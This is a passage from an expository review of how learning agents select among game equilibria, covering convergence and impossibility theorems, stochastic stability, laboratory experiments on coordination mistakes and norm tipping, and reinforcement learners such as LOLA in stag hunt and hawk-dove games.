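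Without exploration, $\dot D$ is zero and the agents keep circling the equilibrium. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) describe this cycling in symmetric zero-sum games and add that the distance grows when agents learn in discrete steps. They also note that most games combine a part that has a potential with a part that produces cycles. Neither of the two arguments above covers such mixtures in general.

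### When everyone responds in the same direction

A third argument covers games of strategic complements, in which an agent gains more from choosing the higher of two actions when others choose it too. In the stag hunt, we can call stag the higher action. Suppose that each agent becomes more inclined to hunt stag when others do:

$$\frac{\partial \dot x_k}{\partial x_l} \ge 0 \quad\text{for } l \ne k.$$

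Learning then preserves order, meaning that if one group starts with at least as much stag hunting in every role as another group with the same payoffs and rules, it will have at least as much at every later time. Agents within a group may differ in their payoffs, speeds, exploration rates and decision rules. Morris Hirsch proved that almost every path in such a system approaches the set of equilibria, given some technical conditions and enough links between the agents. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) used this approach to prove convergence for learners who respond noisily to past play.

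Order also helps predict the outcome when we know the starting point only roughly. In the two-role stag hunt, if both roles learn equally fast, starting with 90% hunting stag in one role and 40% in the other leads to "all stag". Any start with at least those percentages also leads there. We can check whether the starting point matters by following only two paths, one from the lowest state and one from the highest. If they end at the same equilibrium, every path between them does too.

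The battle of the sexes has this property, and so does two-role hawk-dove once we swap the labels for one role. But suppose three agents in a circle each want to differ from the next one. If we swap the labels for one agent, two of the agents now want to match the next one, but the third still wants to differ. No relabelling makes all three want to match.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

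*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) uses such a circle to show that no uncoupled learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments may depend on everyone's current behaviour and on its own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Nearly all the rules described so far are uncoupled.

In their game, player $i$ gets $a_i$ if it chooses the first action and the next player doesn't, 1 if it chooses the second action and the next player chooses the first, and 0 if the two match. In equilibrium, each player's mix must make the player before it indifferent. Player 1 therefore chooses the first action with probability

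$$x_1 = \frac{a_3}{1+a_3},$$

which depends on player 3's payoffs and not on its own.

Suppose all three values of $a$ are 1, so each player's equilibrium probability is one half. A slight change in $a_3$ would move player 1's equilibrium probability to a nearby value $y$ and leave the others at one half. Since player 1 cannot see $a_3$, a rule that works in every nearby game must keep player 1 at rest at $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for every such $y$. So $\partial \dot x_1/\partial x_1$ is zero. The same holds for the other two players, so all the diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero and its eigenvalues add up to zero. Reliable convergence requires all the eigenvalues to have negative real parts, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

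*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) gives the theorem's exact conditions: behaviour changes smoothly in continuous time and depends only on the current mixed strategies, and small deviations from the equilibrium die away exponentially. Under these conditions, no single uncoupled rule reaches the Nash equilibrium from every start in every game of certain families, even though each game has only one. The theorem allows success in narrower families, and Hart and Mas-Colell list two-person potential games, two-person zero-sum games and games that players can solve by eliminating dominated actions. They also note that players who know the current strategies and their own payoffs can recognize a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem shows that this information isn't enough to guarantee that they reach one.

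Exploring learners can converge in the three-player game, but the state they reach can differ slightly from the Nash equilibrium. When all values of $a$ are 1, the equal mix is stable under smooth Q-learning if the exploration rate is above 1/4. If $a_3$ is 2 and the exploration rate is 0.5, player 1 settles at 60% instead of the Nash equilibrium's 67%.

Memory gives players another way round the theorem. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, first released in 2025, let each agent keep extra variables, such as a running average of its past payoffs. With these an agent can forecast its payoffs and respond to the forecast. Suppose that the three players learn by replicator dynamics but respond to current payoffs plus $\gamma$ times their rate of change. The eigenvalues that made the equal mix unstable now have real part

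$$\frac{1-\gamma}{(\gamma-1)^2+3}.$$

This is 1/4 without forecasting and negative when $\gamma$ is above 1. If players estimate the rate of change quickly from recent payoffs, the mix is stable for $\gamma$ between 1 and 4.

Toonsi and Shamma proved that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every agent uses all their actions, some uncoupled rule with memory converges to that equilibrium if the agents start close enough to it. The proof requires a regularity condition that almost all games satisfy. The same rule also works in sufficiently similar games, and some agents can build on replicator dynamics while others build on a form of gradient learning.

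No rule of this kind works for all games. Toonsi and Shamma describe pairs of four-player games with the same payoff tables. In one game, the players' payoffs depend on each other in a circle, and in the other, in two pairs. Any rule that makes the mixed equilibrium stable in one game makes it unstable in the other. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) had already shown that for any such rule, some game's only equilibrium is mixed and unstable.

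Some equilibria can also be reached only by learning rules that are poor in other respects. Learners can settle on the half-and-half mix in a simple coordination game only if at least one of them has an internally unstable memory. Toonsi and Shamma give an example of such a learner that ends up choosing its second action even though the first always yields 1 and the second always yields 0. When predicting behaviour in coordination games, it is therefore still safer to assume that the mix is unstable.

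Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction on information in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. Their rules may use everyone's payoffs but must be continuous and deterministic and must stay at any Nash equilibrium. A rule converges if some Lyapunov function falls everywhere outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of them. They found a two-player game with three actions per player in which no such rule converges.

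The equilibria of that game form a closed loop, but the space of all mixed strategies has no hole. If a learning rule took every state to the loop and had a Lyapunov function, the whole space would have to shrink continuously into a thin ring around the loop, which is impossible for a space without a hole. This argument only rules out convergence with a Lyapunov function. Some rules lead every starting point to the loop without one, but under arbitrarily small disturbances the state can leave the loop, cross the interior and return.

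The theorem doesn't apply to most games, because the loop results from a coincidence in the payoffs. If the equilibria are isolated, a trivial rule converges: choose one equilibrium, move straight towards it, and slow down near any others so as to stop if the path meets one. This rule requires finding an equilibrium first, which can take impractically long in large games. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) proved in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that this rule and two broader classes cannot all be quick to compute unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are false. They conjecture the same of every convergent rule.

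*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) extends the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, where each player is within a small margin of its best payoff. This version holds for a non-negligible set of games, with margins up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. However, it makes the demanding assumption that every approximate equilibrium is a possible final state of learning.

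Random search avoids both impossibility theorems. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be almost certain to reach a pure equilibrium if there is one. Under one such rule, a player repeats its action if nobody changed actions between the last two rounds and its own action is a best reply. Otherwise, it chooses at random. The search ends when the players happen to play the same equilibrium two rounds in a row.

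Even when learning doesn't reach an equilibrium, we can describe where it goes. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose predicting the set of states to which the system can return with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. Every learning process approaches this set, but the prediction may be vague. For example, in matching pennies under replicator dynamics, the set contains every state.

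### Turning an unknown start into a probability

If learning has several possible outcomes, a map of the basins of attraction predicts which one the agents will reach from a known starting point. Hu and colleagues apply this to the battle of the sexes by following the full distribution of regrets until the differences within each population have vanished, then reading the final equilibrium from the map for identical agents.

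If the start is unknown, the same map gives a probability. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability density of starting at state $x$. The chance of reaching equilibrium $e$ is

$$P(e) = \int_{\text{basin of } e} \rho(x)\,dx.$$

When all starting points are equally likely, the probability that learning reaches a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction's share of the total volume of starting points. Mehta and colleagues suggest estimating outcomes this way. Biggar and colleagues go further and propose defining a game's solution as the rule that turns a distribution of starting points into a distribution of outcomes under replicator dynamics.

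When the hunters' starting strategies are unknown, the chance that they end up hunting stag depends heavily on how those strategies are distributed. In a single population of 100 hunters, at least 67 must start with stag for the group to end there. If every starting share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance is about one third. If each hunter chooses by tossing a fair coin, the chance is about 0.04%, because the share starting with stag will almost certainly be close to one half. If each hunter independently starts with stag with probability 70%, it is 78%. Large groups whose members choose their first strategy independently are therefore more predictable than basin volumes suggest, provided we know the average probability of starting with stag.

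Sometimes a probability is the best prediction available. *α-Rank* ranks agents by simulating evolution with rare mutations. In the battle of the sexes, it predicts that two populations spend equal time at each of the two conventions.

### Which equilibrium lasts, and who chooses the mistakes?

When agents make occasional mistakes, the starting point eventually stops mattering, and one-half-dominance becomes a useful criterion for predicting the outcome. An action is one-half-dominant if it is the best reply whenever at least half of the others use it. In two-action games within one population, this is the same as risk dominance, but the definition also applies to games with more actions.

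If everyone in a large population uses a one-half-dominant action and mistakes are uniform, more than half must err together before another action becomes a best reply. From any other state, mistakes by half of the population are enough to bring everyone to the one-half-dominant action. Glenn Ellison (2000) showed that an equilibrium lasts whenever leaving it takes more mistakes than reaching it from any other state. For 100 hunters, leaving "all hare" takes 67 mistakes and reaching it takes at most 34.

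With two actions and one population, the criterion holds for many other kinds of mistakes. Lawrence Blume (2003) showed that it holds whenever the chance of a mistake depends on the payoff loss in the same way for both actions, as under logit choice. Newton's theorem extends it to populations whose agents follow different rules or have different payoffs, as long as each agent's rule favours the same action. The criterion doesn't predict an outcome in the battle of the sexes, where the two roles prefer different actions at even odds. It can also fail when agents judge their payoffs against a fixed aspiration, as in Binmore and Samuelson's model.

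James Bergin and Barton Lipman (1996) raised a more basic objection in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If the chance of a mistake can vary from state to state, then for any strict equilibrium, some choice of these chances makes it the one that lasts. Consider the ten hunters from the earlier section, who leave stag after four mistakes and hare after seven. Suppose they err with probability $\varepsilon$ when hare is the best reply, but with probability $\varepsilon^2$ when stag is. The probability of leaving hare is then of order $\varepsilon^7$, and the probability of leaving stag is of order $(\varepsilon^2)^4 = \varepsilon^8$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, leaving stag is less likely, so stag now lasts even though the payoffs are the same.

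Payoffs alone therefore cannot determine which equilibrium lasts. Bergin and Lipman concluded that theorists need to say which patterns of mistakes are reasonable. One way to do this is to derive mistakes from a model of choice. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull (2002) assumed that avoiding mistakes takes effort, so players are more careful when more is at stake. The chances of error then vary between states but shrink at similar enough rates that the risk-dominant equilibrium still lasts in two-action games.

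Another response is to measure the mistakes, as Hwang and colleagues did for contracts. Measurement also shows how much error rates would have to differ to change the prediction. Suppose that 100 hunters err 5% of the time when hare is the best reply. For the group to spend more time at stag, they would have to err less than about 0.26% of the time when stag is the best reply. That is about one-twentieth as often, even though a lone mistake at stag loses only 2 points and a lone mistake at hare loses 4. Such a large difference seems unlikely, so the prediction of hare is fairly secure in this example.

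### How long would it take?

Knowing which equilibrium lasts is of little use if the agents never get there. Suppose that 100 hunters start at "all stag", and each errs with probability 1% in every round. The group switches only if at least 34 hunters err in the same round, which has probability

$$\sum_{m=34}^{100}\binom{100}{m}(0.01)^m(0.99)^{100-m} \approx 3.0\times10^{-42}.$$

The average wait is therefore about $3\times10^{41}$ rounds, or about $10^{34}$ years at one round per second. If hunters err 10% of the time, the wait falls to about 14 billion rounds, and at 20% it falls to about 1,400. For a large, well-mixed group with rare mistakes, the starting point is the better basis for a prediction.

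Ellison (1993) showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that waiting times can be much shorter when agents interact only with their neighbours. If the same 100 hunters stand in a ring and each responds only to the two beside it, one neighbour who hunts hare is enough to make hare the better choice. If two adjacent hunters choose hare by mistake in the same round, each gives the other a reason to continue, and hare spreads by one hunter on each side per round. At a 1% mistake rate, such a pair appears about once in 100 rounds, and hare then takes 49 more rounds to cover the ring. The average wait is at most about 150 rounds, and may be shorter because single mistakes can spread too. A larger ring doesn't lengthen the wait for hare to take over any particular neighbourhood.

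Differences between hunters can stop this spread before it reaches everyone. Suppose two adjacent hunters get 14 from a shared stag instead of 10. Their threshold falls to 40%, so each keeps hunting stag as long as the other does, even after everyone else has switched to hare. Someone who knew only the average payoff would not predict this.

*Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection* (Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young, 2013) shows that selection can be fast even in a well-mixed population. Under logit choice, moderate noise removes the less durable equilibrium, so the population doesn't have to wait for many mistakes to coincide. In the stag hunt, the "all stag" equilibrium disappears when the exploration rate exceeds about 0.64. At that rate, a hunter surrounded by stag hunters errs only 4% of the time. At a rate of 1, a large population that starts at "all stag" falls to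 half stag after an average of 3.8 revisions per hunter, regardless of its size.

At a rate of 1, hunters at "all stag" make logit mistakes 12% of the time, only slightly more than the 10% uniform error rate that led to a wait of 14 billion rounds. Logit mistakes make the wait so much shorter because they become more common as stag hunting declines. Each hunter who stops hunting stag reduces what the others lose by stopping, which makes them more likely to stop too. Uniform mistakes don't have this feedback, so the average error rate isn't enough to predict the waiting time.

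*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in the worst case, any uncoupled process needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players to come within some fixed margin of Nash equilibrium, even if each player has only two actions. With two players, the number of rounds grows at least as a power of the number of actions. These bounds concern the hardest games, and the stag hunt is far easier, but they show that a guarantee of eventual convergence may be useless in practice.

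The next table lists what each set of conditions allows us to predict, and which differences between agents it permits.

| Conditions | Permitted differences | Prediction | Not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted potential game, smooth Q-learning, small steps | payoff scale, speed, exploration rate | learning converges to quantal response equilibria | which one, if there are several |
| Weighted zero-sum game, smooth Q-learning with exploration, small steps | payoff scale, speed, exploration rate | the unique equilibrium and a minimum rate of approach | nothing about the final state |
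| Strategic complements, responses that rise with others' actions | payoffs, speed, exploration rate, decision rule | convergence from almost every start, with limits on the outcome | the exact outcome from a roughly known start |
| Known learning rules and starting state | any that the model includes | the equilibrium reached first | which equilibrium lasts |
| Known learning rules and distribution of starts | any that the model includes | a probability for each equilibrium | the result of a single run |
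| One-half-dominant action in one population, uniform mistakes | payoffs, if the action is one-half-dominant for every agent | the equilibrium that lasts | how soon agents reach it |
| Local interaction, or logit noise high enough to leave one equilibrium | limited differences in payoffs | fast selection | behaviour in isolated clusters |
| Any game, agents that know only their own payoffs | any | no general guarantee of Nash equilibrium | whether, where and when learning settles |

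## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

In a laboratory experiment, researchers set the payoffs and record every choice, so they can test the parts of a learning model separately. People may follow the assumed learning rule but make mistakes that the model doesn't allow for. They may also behave as the model assumes but not play long enough to reach the equilibrium it predicts.

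### Players who learn at different speeds

Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1994) had groups of five players each choose a number between 0 and 1 in every round. A player's payoff fell with the distance between their choice and $wM(1-M)$, where $M$ was the group's median choice and $w$ was a constant. The game has two equilibria, one where everyone chooses 0 and one where everyone chooses $1-1/w$. Both give every player the maximum payoff, so payoff dominance selects neither. Fogale, Pellizzari and Warglien (2007) report in *Learning and equilibrium selection in a coordination game with heterogeneous agents* that every group converged to the second equilibrium in fewer than 15 rounds. This happened both at $w = 2.47$, where that equilibrium is 0.60, and at $w = 3.87$, where it is 0.74.

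Best replies explain why no group settled at 0. If the median is slightly above 0, the best choice is about $w$ times as high, so the group moves away. But at $w = 3.87$, best replies would also drive players away from the other equilibrium, because they overshoot it. When the median is 0.01 above that equilibrium, the best choice is about 0.019 below it. Since people did converge to it, they probably moved only part of the way towards the best choice.

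Van Huyck and his coauthors modelled this caution with a single representative player. Fogale and colleagues instead simulated five players, each moving a fraction $\lambda_i$ of the way towards the last round's best choice. If all five have the same $\lambda$, the equilibrium at $w = 3.87$ is stable when $\lambda$ is below 0.70. In simulations where $\lambda_i$ differed between players, the group converged if at least three players were below 0.70. With two below it, the group came close to the equilibrium, and with one or none it did not converge.

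A short calculation accounts for this pattern. If players respond to the group's average instead of its median, which made little difference in most of the simulations, the equilibrium is stable when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{2-\lambda_i} < \frac{1}{w-2}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.535 at $w = 3.87$. If slow players have a speed of 0.35 and fast ones 0.85, the left-hand side is 0.42 with three slow players, 0.53 with two and 0.63 with one. If all five players had the average speed of the group with two slow players, the left-hand side would be 0.48, so unequal speeds make this equilibrium slightly less stable.

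The simulations show that differences in speed are compatible with the quick convergence of real groups, but they don't show that real players had these speeds. Fogale and colleagues did find that players tended to move towards the best choice in seven of eight sessions, though they note that other learning rules would also fit this result.

### What kinds of mistakes do people make?

Researchers can identify a mistake only if they have a rule that people usually follow. In three sets of experiments, more than 90% of choices were best replies to what others had done in the previous round. The researchers call the remaining choices deviations rather than mistakes, because some were deliberate.

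In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran 12 sessions of Neary's game of competing conventions, each with 20 people and 200 rounds. Members of Group A preferred to match on $a$, and members of Group B on $b$. In every treatment, it was an equilibrium for everyone to choose $a$, for everyone to choose $b$, or for each group to choose its own favourite. After each round, participants saw how many people had chosen each action.

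About 8% of choices were deviations from the best reply, and they came mostly from the group that disliked it. When $a$ was the best reply, members of Group B deviated 18% to 35% of the time, depending on the payoffs, and members of Group A only 1% to 7%. When $b$ was the best reply, Group A deviated more. People who had just deviated did so again about half the time, while those who had just played a best reply deviated only 3% to 4% of the time. Deviations therefore depended on the previous round, whereas models that count mistakes usually treat them as independent from round to round. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness to others.

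Lim and Neary conclude that people deviated less when the best reply paid more, but that the payoff from deviating had no effect. Logit choice predicts both effects, because it depends on the difference between the two payoffs. However, the effects are hard to separate in their game, because the alternative pays less when the best reply pays more. In one treatment, a member of Group A who saw ten others choose $a$ could get 0.30 from $a$ or 0.20 from $b$. If all 19 others chose $a$, the payoffs were 0.57 and 0. The effect of the best reply's payoff was statistically clear in the pooled data but in only one of the three treatments, so these results are weak evidence against logit choice.

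Network experiments support logit choice more clearly. In Mäs and Nax (2016), *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, 96% of decisions were best replies, and people deviated less often when deviating would lose them more money. People also differed in how they deviated. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, report that these data came from 13 groups of 20 people, who played for 150 rounds. They estimated an exploration rate of about 0.67 in units of the game's payoffs. At that rate, people make a mistake that loses 1 point 18% of the time and one that loses 3 points 1% of the time.

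Unlike Lim and Neary, Mäs and Nax found little sign that deviations came in runs. Differences in what participants knew may explain this. Lim and Neary's participants knew both groups' payoffs, so they could see who might join a protest. Participants in Mäs and Nax's network experiments saw only their neighbours' choices, not their neighbours' payoffs.

Hwang and colleagues tested the contract game with ten people in each role, five possible contracts and five sessions of 200 rounds. Of 1,012 deviations, 844 (83%) could be read as attempts to get more than the best reply offered. If people had picked at random among the other contracts, about 62% of deviations would have looked like demands for more, because people often had more contracts above their best reply than below it. People were therefore biased toward demanding more, but less strongly than one would infer from the 83% alone.

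The poorer side also deviated more. Under the commonly used contract that most favoured one role, people in that role deviated 2% of the time and people in the other role 11%. This fits logit choice. It also fits Lim and Neary's rule, because someone who leaves an established contract usually loses the whole payoff that the best reply would have earned.

Together these experiments count against uniform mistakes, since the rate of deviation depended on payoffs, group or both. They support intentional mistakes as a tendency rather than a strict rule. If people never deviated against their own interest, and deviated often enough, Lim and Neary's groups would have spent much of their time with each side using its own favourite action, but none of the groups did.

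### Which equilibrium did the groups reach?

The effect of roles matched the theory. Lim and Neary report that in the hawk-dove experiment by Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, a single population stayed near the mixed equilibrium, while two populations moved to an equilibrium where one population played hawk and the other played dove.

Deviations also changed outcomes where logit choice predicted they would. In Mäs and Helbing's first study, people stood in a ring and played with the two nearest neighbours on each side. Each person got 1 point for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own favourite colour. Favourites alternated around the ring. If everyone starts with their favourite and always plays a best reply, nobody changes colour.

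With a bonus of 1 point, a person at that starting point loses only 1 point by switching, and two well-placed deviations can lead others to switch in turn. All three groups with this bonus quickly settled on a single colour and kept it. With a bonus of 3 points, switching loses 3 points and neighbours rarely have a reason to follow, and all three groups kept their different colours for 150 rounds.

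The second study linked people only to neighbours with the opposite favourite. With the 1-point bonus, best replies now lead everyone to switch colour every round, so neighbours keep failing to match. Logit choice, which adds random mistakes to best replies, predicts the same endless switching. The participants noticed the pattern, stopped following the best-reply rule and soon agreed on one colour in all three groups.

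Lim and Neary's treatments are useful for comparing mistake rules because the rules predict different long-run equilibria in two of them.

| Members of Group A and Group B | Uniform mistakes | Logit mistakes | Intentional mistakes | Where play converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | all $b$ | all $b$ | all $b$ | all $b$ |
| 12 and 8 | all $a$ | all $a$ | all $b$ | all $a$ |
| 15 and 5 | all $a$ | all $b$ | all $b$ | all $a$ |

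The model with uniform mistakes predicts every outcome correctly, although people's actual mistakes were not uniform. This is probably because the sessions showed which equilibrium was easy to reach, rather than which one lasts. Except in one unusually volatile session, groups moved between the two shared conventions only by passing through the split. With 15 and 5 members, one deviation is enough to move a group from the split towards "all $a$", but moving it towards "all $b$" takes seven in the same round. With 12 and 8 members, it takes two deviations to move towards "all $a$" and four towards "all $b$". Anyone who knew a group was at the split could therefore have predicted "all $a$" in both treatments without a theory of the long run.

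The contract experiment has the same problem. Participants' deviations resembled intentional logit mistakes, which favour the egalitarian contract in the long run, yet three of the five sessions ended at the Nash contract and only one at the egalitarian one. Hwang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about long-run norms from this. If members of one role deviate independently 11% of the time, and at least five of the ten must do so in the same round to dislodge a contract, this would happen about once in 400 rounds, twice the length of a session. To measure how long each contract lasts, researchers would need to see it dislodged many times.

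Longer sessions would not fully solve the problem. In Lim and Neary's data, people deviated less as the session went on, but the usual long-run calculation assumes that the mistake rule stays constant. If deviations become rare quickly enough, a group may stay at the equilibrium it has already reached.

Information from outside the game can matter too. In the main contract experiment, participants did not know what the other role got from each contract. In three pilot sessions they knew this, and all three groups reached the egalitarian contract within a few rounds. They may have been applying a norm of equal division that they already knew.

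Experiments that compare risk dominance with payoff dominance also disagree. Lim and Neary cite a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which groups above a certain size consistently ended at the worse but risk-dominant equilibrium. But Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012) found in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* that experienced players coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was riskier. Players' reactions to deviations also gave the researchers reason to doubt that noise favours risk dominance.

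### When does a minority change a norm?

Tipping experiments can measure, in short sessions, how many people must change before the rest follow. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied 1,020 participants in 54 groups, most of which had 20 members. In each round, people met a random partner and chose blue or green. Everyone preferred blue at first, and then individuals' preferences switched to green at random times until everyone preferred green. When a pair's choices differed, both people paid a penalty, and the one whose colour was less common paid more.

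Let $b$ be the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and $p$ the maximum penalty. Someone who expects to have no influence on others should switch to green once the share choosing green reaches

$$\tau = \frac12 - \frac{b}{2p}.$$

Six groups took part in each condition.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 |
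| Participants choose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Faster feedback about others' choices | 43% | 1 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for early adopters | 43% | 3 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 |
| Poll of preferences in round 14 | 43% | 5 |

In the first four conditions, a threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 groups. The model assumes that people differ in $\gamma$, the number of rounds by which they think their own switch will bring the change forward. A person's own threshold is $\tfrac12 - (1+\gamma)\,b/2p$, and the person is willing to go first if it is zero or less. This requires a $\gamma$ of about 6 rounds at a tipping threshold of 43%, but only 1.5 at 30%. In the distribution of $\gamma$ that Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the data, 55% of people are willing to go first at a tipping threshold of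 30% but only about 1% are at 43%, so a typical group of 20 has nobody willing to start at the higher threshold.

The last five conditions show that payoffs alone do not determine whether a group tips. With the same 43% threshold, a poll raised the number of groups that tipped from none to five, because it gave people a reason to expect others to change. Rewarding early adopters produced more of them in every group, but half the groups still did not tip. Participants who set the penalty themselves made it too high for most groups to change, and raised it further over time.

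People who tolerated risk and disliked conformity were more likely to switch away from blue early. The change they started benefited others, but most of them would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue.

Differences that do not appear in the payoff table can also stop tipping. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran an online experiment around the 2020 US presidential election. Each group contained only Republicans or only Democrats, who repeatedly met random partners and earned more money when both chose the same option. Once a group had settled on one of two options, the researchers changed the payoffs for a random half of its members so that the other option was always better for them. Some groups saw the options labeled with neutral symbols, and others saw them labeled with pictures of Trump and Biden.

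With neutral labels, the change spread well beyond the people whose payoffs had changed. The spread was 69% of the largest possible, so roughly 85% of a group ended up choosing the new option. With political labels, the change did not spread significantly, and people kept mismatching. The same labels had helped groups coordinate at first, when every Republican group settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden.

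A few people who cared more about the label than the money could have caused this failure. Members whose payoffs had not changed would earn more from the new option only if more than half of the others chose it. Even if most of the targeted half switched, a few refusals would keep the share below that level, and the untargeted members would then have a financial reason to stay with the old option, whatever they felt about the labels.

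The result also depends on which people an intervention reaches. *When norm change hurts* (2024) reports that a small intervention aimed at one segment of a mixed population can be better at causing tipping than a large one. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 will switch once 30% have done so, and the other 40 will switch only at 70%. If an intervention persuades all 60 of the easily moved people, change stops at 60%. If it persuades 30 of the reluctant people instead, the 60 follow, the share reaches 90%, and the last 10 switch too. Ehret and colleagues chose their targets at random, so their experiment doesn't test this strategy, but the people who refused to switch show why persuading the reluctant might be difficult.

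## Do AI agents that learn or converse select equilibria in the same way?

Artificial agents are easier to test than people because researchers can choose an agent's learning rule, or measure its choice probabilities, before the agents interact. Researchers can then check whether an equation predicts the group's behaviour or only describes it afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learners, which adjust their policies after each reward, and language models, which read a description of the game so far and reply with a choice.

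### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Policy gradient is a basic reinforcement learning method that changes a policy in whichever direction most increases the agent's expected payoff. It treats the other agents' policies as fixed, although they are learning too. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method, known as LOLA, that looks one step ahead. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of two agents' policies and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their expected payoffs, agent 1 tries to increase

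$$v_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial\theta_2},$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that agent 2 would take under policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$. Agent 1 thus allows for the effect of its own behaviour on what agent 2 learns.

In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026) simulated populations of 200,000 agents that learned by one method or the other. The agents' starting policies were spread around an even mix of actions. At each step, every agent met a random partner and then updated its policy. An earlier version of the study, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has the detailed results.

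| Game | Policy gradient | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | everyone hunts hare | everyone hunts stag |
| Hawk-dove | mostly near-pure hawks and near-pure doves, averaging the mixed equilibrium | the same, but the average takes longer to settle |
| Rock-paper-scissors | three groups, each almost always playing one action | every agent plays all three actions equally often |

In this stag hunt, hunting hare always pays 1, hunting stag together pays $s$ to each hunter, and hunting stag alone pays nothing. Stag is therefore the better choice when more than $1/s$ of the others hunt it. We can work out what LOLA adds. For an agent that hunts stag with probability $p_1$ and meets a partner who does so with probability $p_2$, the push towards stag is proportional to

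$$(s p_2 - 1) + 2\eta\,\big[p_2(1-p_2)\big]^2\, s\,(2s p_1 - 1).$$

The first term is stag's ordinary payoff advantage, and the second comes from influencing the partner. With $s = 1.8$, $\eta = 1$ and both probabilities at one half, the first term is −0.10 and the second is +0.18, so a policy-gradient learner moves towards hare from this point and a LOLA learner moves towards stag.

In populations that mixed the two kinds of learner, Bouteiller and colleagues found that at $s = 1.8$, LOLA learners brought everyone to stag only when they made up more than 86% of the population. Based on the numbers above, if every agent started at exactly one half, the average should begin to rise once LOLA learners passed 56%. The simulated threshold is probably higher because starting policies varied, and a partner whose policy is already close to pure is hard to influence. The threshold falls as $s$ increases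 and reaches zero at $s = 2$, as expected, because the tipping point $1/s$ is then one half, the average starting policy.

LOLA learners in such a population wrongly assume that they will benefit from influencing their partners. With 200,000 agents, an agent will almost never meet the same partner again, so it gains practically nothing by influencing one. At first, stag yields a lower reward than hare, so the LOLA learners lose by moving towards it. But if there are enough LOLA learners, the whole population benefits, including the policy-gradient learners.

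Bouteiller and colleagues expected each population to behave somewhat like a single agent learning against a copy of itself. This expectation held in the stag hunt but not in hawk-dove. A LOLA learner playing against its copy ends up playing hawk 70% of the time, which is not an equilibrium and lowers both payoffs. In the large population, however, the average settled at the mixed equilibrium. When half the population used LOLA and half used the other method, the LOLA learners were no more likely than the others to become hawks.

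The agents' softmax policies, which have the same form as logit choice, help explain why individuals specialise. In a two-action game, policy gradient changes an action's probability $p$ at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$, so agents learn very slowly once they nearly always choose one action. Bouteiller and colleagues found that this slowdown trapped policy-gradient learners near pure actions in rock-paper-scissors. After about 4,000 steps, small imbalances between the groups playing each action started a cycle, in which a few agents at a time switched to the action that beat the largest group. LOLA learners brought everyone to an equal mix of the three actions, even when 70% of the population used policy gradient.

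### How anticipation can enlarge a basin

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, asked how such a method changes the probability of reaching a chosen equilibrium. They studied Meta-MAPG, which looks several learning steps ahead. Its update is

$$F(\phi) = v(\phi) + \lambda\,\big[M_{\text{own}}(\phi) + M_{\text{peer}}(\phi)\big],$$

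where $\phi$ contains all agents' policy parameters, $v$ is the ordinary policy gradient and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's present policy affects its own later learning. The peer-learning term accounts for how it affects the other agents' learning.

In a two-agent stag hunt, Shcherbinin and colleagues started learning from each point on a 21-by-21 grid of policies. Policy gradient led to stag from 27.0% of the starting points, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. They then identified which term was responsible using 100 paired runs in each game.

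| Method | Stag hunt: runs that reached cooperation | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: runs that reached cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

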